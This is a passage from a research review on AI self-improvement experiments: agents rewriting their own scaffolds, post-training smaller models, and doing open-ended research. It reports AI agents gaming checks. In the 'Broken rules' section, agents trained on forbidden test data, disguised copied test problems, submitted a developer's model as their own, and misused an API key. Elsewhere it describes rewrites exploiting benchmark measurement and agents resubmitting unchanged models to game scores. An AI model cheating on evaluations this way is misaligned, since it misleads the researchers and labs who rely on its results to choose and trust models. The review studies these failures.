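| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: contest optimisation problems | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine learning research code | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
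| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent are solid on the first three benchmarks. The weather result is striking, but it comes from a single task with three runs, and the starting and production agents' scores varied widely between runs. Switching to stronger models gave mixed results. All three models that Srikanth and colleagues tried did better on ALE-Bench with the rewritten scaffold, and Gemini 3 Flash with that scaffold beat the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original one. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 showed no clear gain from the rewritten scaffold.

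In the main run, the production agent did all the rewriting, so the agent that did the research tasks improved while the one doing the rewriting stayed the same. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test" in which the self-improved agent from step 47 drove the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps and the production agent drove it in three others, all from the same starting point. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The step-47 agent seemed to reach that level in fewer steps, but with only three runs each, the researchers consider the test inconclusive. Whether the rewriter improves matters more for compounding than the benchmark gains do, because without a better rewriter each round starts with the same ability to improve the next.

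### The cost of checking changes

Every proposed rewrite needs a test, and most rewrites fail. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how much this costs. They gave agents a stream of 105 software tasks and another of 89 terminal tasks, using two fixed models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The agents could learn from each task only after the test program had scored it, so every score reflects performance on a new task. The total cost in tokens is

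N_total = N_task + N_RSI

where N_task covers the work itself and N_RSI, the "RSI tax", covers every attempt to improve the agent, including failed ones.

For the three methods that search for better scaffolds or skills, checking made up 75%, 78% and 94% of the tax, or between about 48% and 61% of all tokens, including those for the actual work. Checking uses so many tokens because it repeatedly reruns the agent on old tasks. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, the EvoSkill method used 497 million tokens to re-score versions it already had and 182 million on the tasks themselves.

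A far simpler method let the agent revise one short note of lessons from its failures after every four tasks, without testing whether the revision helped. It matched or beat the accuracy of all three search methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. It was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than an agent that never changed and used 3.6% more tokens. The search methods were less reliable. Meta-Harness, which rewrites the control code, gained 7.8 points on the terminal tasks with DeepSeek and lost 1.1 with GPT-6 Luna. These are single runs in one task order, and one terminal task is worth about 1.1 points, so the ranking could change. Zhang, Li and Wang didn't test whether a scaffold built with one model helped the other.

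The notes use few resources, which is a strong argument against running a search on streams this short. A longer stream might favour the search, because the benefits of an improved scaffold can add up over many later tasks and outweigh the resources spent finding it, while the 2,048-token limit restricts how much a note can hold.

Figures for the other systems are less complete. The Self-Improving Coding Agent spent about $3,200 over all rounds on the 100 problems from its two public benchmarks, estimated from the average cost per problem. Checking therefore took at least 46% of the $7,000, and more once its two home-made benchmarks are included. Srikanth and colleagues say that testing rewrites cost far more than proposing them, but they don't say what share of the total went to testing. Zhang and colleagues saved money by testing weak agents on only 10 problems and strong ones on up to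 200.

ELITE, described by Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, avoids the expense of running candidate agents on tasks. The model writes seven separate changes to the same agent, compares the code, and combines the parts that fit together. Simple automatic checks confirm only that the result starts up and runs properly. With the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, a run cost about $8 and took five hours. In the same setting, the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $45 and took 43 hours. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as judging an agent by its whole line of descendants, cost $30 and took 16 hours. Without the automatic checks, ELITE's average score over three benchmarks fell to 52%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

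### Higher scores without better agents

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring agents will also keep some that were just lucky. Suppose 80 agents are equally good and each solves 40% of problems in the long run. On a test of 50 problems, their scores will typically differ from 40% by about seven points, and the best of the 80 will score around 57%. A researcher who reported only that agent would report a 17-point gain even though no agent was better than the others.

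The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a milder version of this effect. On the 50 Polyglot problems that guided its search, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

Agents can also adapt to the specific problems in the test. Ren and colleagues had the two Gödel machines choose changes by their scores on 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, then tested the resulting agents on other problems. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs of each method.

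| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (60 problems) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two systems that saw test scores gained over 26 points on the problems they had practised on and almost nothing on the other benchmarks. Overfitting probably explains part of this pattern, but ELITE gained nearly as much on the same 60 problems without ever running them, so those problems must have left a lot of room for ordinary improvements. The results conflict with the transfer that Zhang and colleagues found with an older model. Ren and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, in a comparison that favours their own method, so an independent repeat would be valuable. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, both rivals did gain on SWE-bench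 Verified, though less than ELITE.

A third kind of false gain comes from exploiting the way a test measures success. An agent may write a routine that runs fast in the benchmark but slows down or crashes inside a real training program. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this on 38 combinations of routine and training program. The starting agent produced such false speed-ups in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%. The drop is encouraging because the grade did not reward it, but 32% is still high for an agent meant to improve training code.

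AIDE² guards against this by hiding from the agent the data used to decide which rewrites to keep. About a quarter of the rewrites that failed on the hidden data had beaten the current version on the scores the agent could see. If the system had used only the visible scores, it would have kept these rewrites and built on them.

The scoring program for one task in the hidden grade crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Any points the patch added to the grade came from repairing the test, not from better research. The patch was harmless, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own hidden grade. A different patch could have raised the grade dishonestly, so the four outside benchmarks are better evidence than the grade.

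### Where the gains level off

Better scaffolds let a fixed model work for longer without help. The original AIDE² agent put its full history into many of its prompts, and 53 benchmark runs ended early because the prompt became too long for the model to read. The rewritten agent keeps a short summary instead, and none of its runs ended this way. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were about 50 times shorter by the end. This is a gain in autonomy, but every task came with a clear numerical goal, so the agent never had to decide what was worth doing.

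Most of the improvement came early. In the AIDE² results above, the first 47 steps produced 70% of the final gain on ALE-Bench and 96% on FML-Bench. On the other two benchmarks, the later rewrites added nothing. The ignition test fits this pattern, since the average grade ended near 0.78, about where the original run had finished, whether the self-improved agent or the production agent did the rewriting. One run of ELITE went from 60% to 81.7% with its first successful update, and the next four together added only five points.

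The Self-Improving Coding Agent provides the clearest sign of a limit set by the model. Robeyns and colleagues also tested the agent on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where o3-mini alone scores 87% and 79%. The full agent started at an average of 76%, below the model on its own, and the rewrites brought little improvement. The scaffold had little to add because the model could already do the whole task in one go. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and the extra reasoning steps may have disrupted the model's own reasoning.

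In one experiment, the gains did not plateau early. Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to an established coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from September 2026. The agent's score on the 60 SWE-bench Pro problems rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80% after three and 83.3% after six. It also gained eight points on SWE-bench Verified and six on Polyglot. Even an agent with a strong model and a decent scaffold therefore had room to improve.

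The experiments suggest that performance levels off within tens of rewrites, at a level that depends on both the model and how poor the first scaffold was. They are too short and too noisy to locate the limit, and some of the flattening may occur because the benchmarks have few unsolved problems left. A longer run with the same model and fresh tests at every stage would distinguish between these explanations. Robeyns et al. and Zhang et al. both propose having the agent also retrain the model it runs on.

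## Experiments in which agents train other models

An agent that rewrites only its scaffold keeps the model it started with. To test whether agents can also improve models, several groups have given agents a pretrained model and some computing power and told them to post-train it.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the standard test of this ability. It gives each agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access, one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip and ten hours. The agent gets no training code, data or settings, and nobody answers its questions. The four base models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each is paired with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 separate jobs, and each job produces its own specialised model.

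The agent has few restrictions. It may not train on the benchmark's questions or answers, change the scoring script, or submit a model that it didn't train from the supplied base model. It may score its model on the target benchmark as often as it likes, so the test is never hidden. A second AI agent then checks the code for violations, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It found a public data set, wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The progress bar showed an estimate of nearly 15 hours for the full run, so checking it early would have saved more than half of the time limit. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, found that a missing configuration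 file had stopped the trained model from loading, and trained once more on 30,000 examples. The score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the run cost $4.62 in API charges.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 23.2%. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the same models scored 51.1%, and the untrained base models 7.5%. The table gives averages over the four base models, in percent. "Prompted" means an untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

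| Benchmark | Weight | Untrained | Prompted | Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 22.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 22.5 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy: medical conversations | 18.4 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval: short Python functions | 10.6 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 9.4 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
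| ArenaHard: creative writing | 9.0 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL: calling software functions | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Overall | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The weight of each benchmark is proportional to

1 / (s_instruct − s_base)

where s_instruct is the score of the developers' versions and s_base that of the untrained models. A benchmark on which instruction tuning adds little therefore counts for more. With these weights, the overall score also has a simple meaning. Opus 4.6 gained 15.7 of a possible 43.6 points, so on average it closed 36% of the gap on each benchmark.

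Much of that gain required little research ability. Base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and an agent can fix this with a short round of training on examples. On GPQA, the base models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options, and Opus 4.6 raised them to about that level. Putting a few examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the base models' overall score to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's trained models beat that score only because of function calling, and on the other six benchmarks combined they did slightly worse than the prompted models.

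Agents beat the developers' own versions of the models in three cases. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version, and another run took SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84%. On GPQA, an agent got Gemma-3-4B to 33%, against 31%. The GPQA lead could be chance, because it is small, the test has only 448 questions, and the result is one of the best from a large number of runs. The function-calling leads are much clearer, but the comparison favours the agents, which had to improve performance on only one benchmark, while Google wanted one model that could also chat, reason, write code and behave safely. Still, a specialised model that takes ten hours to train on one chip can be useful inside a laboratory, where a successor system may need a component that does one job well.

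All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples. Only agents based on Claude also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents wrote up to ten versions of a training script, but most versions changed the data or settings and kept the same training method. Many agents also stopped early, some after two or three hours.

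### Broken rules

Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of training on forbidden test material when they extended the benchmark to more agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and, in one case, added suffixes to the function names without changing the logic or the test cases. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train Qwen3-1.7B and then submitted the developer's finished version.

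Some violations look more like mistakes or forgetting. The function-calling data set has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. The same agent had an OpenAI API key that it was allowed to use only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that it couldn't use the key to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key to generate training data. By then, the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could read.

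Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags. The penalty for flagged runs corrects the scores only for cheating that the judge caught, and subtle violations are easy to miss. For example, Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training data aimed at those failures.

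An agent that cheats in this way also misleads whoever uses its model. A laboratory that chose its next model by the resulting score could end up with a successor no better than the old one outside the test.

### Scores since March

Scores have risen quickly. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored about six months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on a new training system, collects more recent results from the benchmark's public release, including 36.2% for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.9% for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI uses a shortened form of the benchmark in its own assessments.

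GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% of the gap to the developers' versions, and correct formatting can't explain that. It beat the prompted base models on all seven benchmarks, including by 24 points in school mathematics and 32 in Python. It exceeded the developers' average on function calling (94.4% against 85%) but fell far below it in competition mathematics (7.5% against 29.2%) and creative writing (26.4% against 70.2%). A small model needs long training on difficult reasoning to do well in competition mathematics, and no simple program can tell good creative writing from bad.

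### AutoTrainess and TrainExplorer

Part of the remaining gap may come from the agents' poor working practices. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the practices of experienced engineers into fixed procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. The agent chooses the data and decides what to try next, but it must use one training framework and do a small test run before a large one. The score rose from 23.2% to 26.9% with GPT-5.4, and from 12.1% to 19.6% with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

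The first of these gains is hard to separate from noise. Rank and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 at 20.2% without the procedures, while TrainExplorer lists it at 19.0%, so the model's starting score varies by about as much as the procedures added. The DeepSeek result is more convincing and suggests that weaker models benefit from human experience they lack. But if a system becomes more useful because people wrote down how to do the job, that doesn't show it can work out the method alone.

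TrainExplorer addresses a different weakness, which is that agents tend to pick a familiar method and keep adjusting it. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites an analysis by Lim and colleagues which found that agents could repair code and rerun training but rarely changed their first strategy in response to results. In TrainExplorer, a planning agent first selects possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. Three other agents then propose a change, carry it out and study the effect. They change one component at a time, because an agent that alters the data and the training method together can't tell which helped.

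With the GLM-5.2 model, the system scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code using the same model. It changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On Qwen3-1.7B, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage, and to 34.2% when the agents could change several components at once. About 45% of the lead over Claude Code comes from function calling, the easiest of the seven benchmarks to improve.

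The final model in TrainExplorer was chosen by its score on the benchmark, and the reported result is its average over three more runs on the same questions. The extra runs remove some of the luck in a single measurement, but they don't correct for adaptation to the questions, which was severe for some of the self-rewriting agents in the previous section. The 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weaker evidence than the same lead on new questions would be.

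### Athanor

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) set a harder task and kept the final test hidden. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, worked as a team for 104 hours. They had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks in a simulated household. The agents chose the data, methods and settings and wrote much of the code, but they could not download or query another model. A second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, measured the same six abilities with different questions.

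On the tests that the agents could see, the score rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's instruction-tuned version. On the hidden tests, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for the developer's version. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the hidden tests runs from −2.0 to +2.6 points, so the two models performed about equally well. Adaptation to the visible questions can't explain the hidden-test result. This result is much better evidence of real training ability than the PostTrainBench scores, though it comes from a single campaign with one base model.

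The agents solved at least one problem that took some insight. One of them noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next word fragment, as it had to on five of the six visible tests. Reinforcement learning hadn't helped because it used randomly sampled answers, which rarely got stuck. The agent changed the program so that a quarter of the practice answers used the most probable fragments, and repetition now lowered the model's reward. In a small check, the number of repeating answers fell from 86 to 18. The agent's next fully tested model scored 57.3, up from 49.7, although the agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems. Within six hours, all four agents were using the change.

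The agents achieved less on their own than the headline figures suggest. People had written starter code that, run unchanged, closed 30% of the gap on the hidden tests. Much of the public data also came from stronger models. One collection of a stronger model's reasoning made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. The ban on teacher models prevented new requests to a teacher, but the agents still used answers that other people had collected from one. The comparison with the developer's model also varied by task, which the average doesn't show. Under the shorter answer limits that applied during the campaign, the team's model did much better than the developer's in the simulated household and worse at logic and mathematics. Without the household tasks, the team's model trailed the developer's by 4.2 points on the hidden tests. The same developer's reasoning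 model, which writes more text for each problem, scored 63.0 on the hidden tests.

The four agents looked at 43 of the 447 available data sets, and all settled on the same main collection within an hour. None ran a controlled comparison with another source. Copies of one model seem to make the same initial choices, which bears on the growth model's open question of how much a large number of AI researchers would duplicate each other's work. These agents duplicated a lot, but four agents in one campaign can't settle the question.

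Athanor also provides rare figures on how the cost and time of such research divide between reasoning and computing. Chips cost about $10,800 and the agents' reasoning cost $1,074. The agents were active about 9% of the time and mostly waited for jobs to finish. Less than 1% of chip time was lost waiting for agents. Faster agents making the same decisions would therefore have shortened the campaign very little. Better decisions could have saved more, since the last six points or so cost about $8,000, roughly two-thirds of the total.

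| System | What the agents decided | Stronger teacher model | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Data, methods, settings and when to stop | No general ban; OpenAI's API reserved for scoring | Visible throughout |
| AutoTrainess | Data, settings and the next experiment, within fixed procedures | Distilled data allowed | Visible throughout |
| TrainExplorer | Data and methods, guided by a library of papers, one change at a time | Same protocol as PostTrainBench | Visible, and used to choose the final model |
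| Athanor | Data, methods, settings and how to combine models | No requests or downloads; public distilled data allowed | Hidden |

All of these agents improve a model by writing programs that train it. Self-Rewriting attempts to skip that step by having a model edit weights directly. This failed for some small models, so it is not yet a general way for a weak model to make itself stronger.

### Faster training code

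Other experiments test whether agents can make training faster. Anthropic has repeatedly given its models the same task of speeding up code that trains a small language model. Its best model made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The trend is impressive, and it comes from one unchanged task. The human figure is harder to use because it covers a working day or less. A person with several weeks might also go far beyond a 4-fold gain, so the results don't mean that AI is 13 times better than people at this work. The result also depends on the starting code, which must have been slow enough to allow a 52-fold gain.

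Gains on well-tuned code are much smaller. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a public project called autoresearch. An agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before. Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a training program that he had already tuned by hand. It found about 20 improvements, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, about 11%.

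An 11% gain on code that an expert had already tuned is a better guide to the likely benefit to a frontier laboratory than a 52-fold gain on slow code. Gains on well-tuned code soon stop because the chips reach their maximum speed. To go further, the agent would have to find a way to train an equally good model with fewer calculations, which is a research problem and much harder to check.

### From small models to large ones

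Karpathy's 20 improvements were found on a small model and also worked on one with twice as many layers. This is encouraging, but frontier training is a far larger jump in scale. A 90-day run on 10,000 chips uses about 260 million times as much compute as five minutes on one chip of the same kind.

Over such a distance the ranking of two methods can reverse. Suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove falls as

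E(C) = k × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing relative to the smallest run. The old method has k = 10 and α = 0.10, and an agent finds a new one with k = 8 and α = 0.08. In the smallest run, the new method has 20% less error. The advantage shrinks as runs grow and disappears at about 70,000 times the computing. At a million times, the new method has about 5% more error than the old one. An agent that only ever ran small experiments would have kept it. The numbers are invented, but the earlier finding that some algorithmic progress appears mainly at large scale suggests that small tests can also go wrong in the other direction and reject ideas that would have helped a frontier model.

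A program running on one chip is usually limited by how fast it can calculate and access memory. A large run on thousands of chips may also spend much of its time moving data between them or recovering from failures, and improving a routine for a single chip doesn't reduce either delay.

Another difficulty is that the small models in these experiments improve partly by imitating much better models. A company training the most capable model in the world has no better model to copy, so it has to rely on people, problems with checkable answers, or its own models' attempts. The final stage of the Athanor campaign gives a hint of how this might go. The agents trained their model on its own best answers, and the first round added only about one point.

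Mistakes also waste more time and compute at larger scale. Athanor's agents started 500 jobs and fully tested 174 versions of their model. They could risk poor ideas because a typical round of reinforcement learning took 1.6 hours and a full test 26 minutes. At frontier scale, an agent would have to predict from a few small runs which changes justify a large one. None of these experiments measures that skill. Zhou and colleagues and *TrainExplorer* both name larger models as an open question.

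The doubts apply less to work that needs only small models. Laboratories use such models to filter data, grade answers and try out ideas, and an agent that trains them well saves researchers' time even if none of its methods work on the main model.

### Pretraining, goals and the next generation

The post-training experiments all start with a model that a company has already pretrained, at a cost far beyond the roughly $12,000 Athanor spent. Autoresearch trains a model from scratch, but a very small one. No public experiment has tested whether an agent could manage a frontier pretraining run.

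In each experiment, people also chose the base model and the abilities to improve, wrote the scoring programs, and decided how much to spend. Even in Athanor, where people gave no research advice, a single message from the operator changed how the agents worked. For the first 15.8 hours, the agents left no notes for each other and shared no models. Then the operator told them that the result would count for the whole team, which had been the rule from the start but wasn't in their instructions. Within a minute, one agent fetched a teammate's model, and from hour 21, every new best model combined the work of several agents.

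The largest omission in these experiments is a second generation. Claude Opus 5.5 trained a model with 4 billion weights, but that model never trained another, and almost certainly couldn't have. Yu and colleagues tried a model with 35 billion weights, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the training agent and got poor results. In the original PostTrainBench tests, several much larger models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 Max, failed to improve their base models. The models produced in these experiments are therefore far from able to produce successors of their own.

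Some researchers have begun to train the agents that train other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that collects records of agents' training experiments, filters them, and uses them to fine-tune agents to do post-training. *RSI-Prime* builds on this with more reliable records and more detailed feedback on long experiments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that logs from campaigns like theirs could be used to train future research agents.

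This brings the experiments closer to bootstrapping, because the model doing the training is also the one that improves. In a full test, the improved agent would train its own replacement, which would then train the next. Each round would allow the same time and chips and use new hidden tests. If the third trainer improved its successor by more than the second had, self-improvement would be accelerating. If the gains shrank with each round, as they did within tens of rewrites in most of the scaffold experiments, training weights would have raised the limit on self-improvement without removing it.

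## Experiments in open-ended research

In the experiments on scaffolds and training, people chose the goal and a program scored the results. Research often starts with a vague question and no way to score the results. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that a researcher has to pick a direction before there is any objective to measure it by. An agent building a successor without human guidance would have to make such choices repeatedly.

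### Papers written by agents

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, was an early attempt to automate the whole research process. Its second version, released in 2025, came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers about them. Three of its papers went to blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

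That result showed that an agent could write a passable workshop paper, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues consider peer review a weak test of research ability (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The NeurIPS conference twice had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Generating papers also costs little, so a developer could submit dozens and report only the successes.

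### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted expert graders and questions whose answers an agent couldn't look up. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, gave each to an agent, and asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question, "Personas", was whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour can be separated into traits and controlled by changing its weights. The other, "TabPFN", was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has lost accuracy because new data differ from earlier data.

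Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit, computing power for experiments and open access to the web. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| API credit used | just over a third | about 40% |

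The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Most of the study's coauthors had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches in the first 14 hours and rejected them all after tests on small or artificial data. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and spent the remaining days writing that up. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The Personas agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to try three methods. After five hours, it had some basic positive results from one method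 and dropped the other two.

Neither agent started over, although their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human graders, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them among dozens of minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. It isn't clear that the reviewer could recognise good research, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

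To check whether the software or the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and had little left to test its final candidate properly. It did find a real data set containing a shift, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But by the researchers' account, this run also produced no new contribution.

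Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, the coauthors' median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. An agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail on both papers about half the time, so two failures hardly contradict that forecast. The agents' mistakes are more informative, because the same ones recurred with two questions, two models and two scaffolds.

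The graders weren't neutral either. They knew an AI system had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were coauthors of the study. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A blind reviewer might have given somewhat higher marks, but some faults don't depend on taste. Both papers ran over the page limit, and a handful of failed attempts can't prove that a detector is impossible.

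The design has other weaknesses. No person tried the questions under the same limits, and the original authors had far more time. The instructions required a paper, which may have led the agents to write up negative results instead of reporting that they had nothing worth publishing. A software bug reset the TabPFN agent 14 times. The study is still good evidence that agents of mid-2026 couldn't be left alone with a question of this kind. Newer models may do better, and the study is only weak evidence about how long this limitation will last.

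### Ten alignment failures

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The study used the model to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

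Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried and build on their code. The score came from three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark b, it used the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

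closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

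For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These results rule out simple memorisation of the tests, though the models were small and researchers already knew how to measure the failures.

Chen and colleagues then collected ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people.

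The comparison heavily favours the agents. The researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The scoring rule also penalises first drafts, because a lack of improvement on just one benchmark makes the whole score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen the scores might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods.

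Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents need people to set the direction. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and thirty let the agents choose, and both groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need such guidance for this work. However, the first direction mattered little because every run could drop its starting idea and try dozens of others. The experiment doesn't show that agents choose as well as people when a team can make only one attempt.

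The agents' choices were fairly uniform. Of their methods for reducing a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. Some agents also tried to cheat. A monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, and in most of these attempts the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

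One part of the study comes close to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger successor. But the agents were optimising against that same test, and a model that does well on ten known failures may still have others that nobody has measured.

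### What a clear score contributes

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a stronger model can't explain the difference. Clear scoring probably explains much of it. In the alignment study, a bad idea got a low score within hours, and the agent's next session started fresh with a ranking of everything tried so far, so the agents could see which approaches to abandon. The agents in the NeurIPS study had to decide for themselves whether an idea was wrong or just badly tested, which of thirty objections mattered, and whether they had answered the question at all.

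In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

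These studies differ in much besides scoring, including the length of each attempt and the standard of success. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, isolated the effect better by hiding the score while keeping the task. Their benchmark has eight AI research problems. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out, so programming skill matters less. The measure is

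compute multiplier = computing the expert needs / computing the model needs

for the same result. A multiplier of 2 means that the model gets there with half the computing. The expert figure comes from the best of at least two human attempts on each problem.

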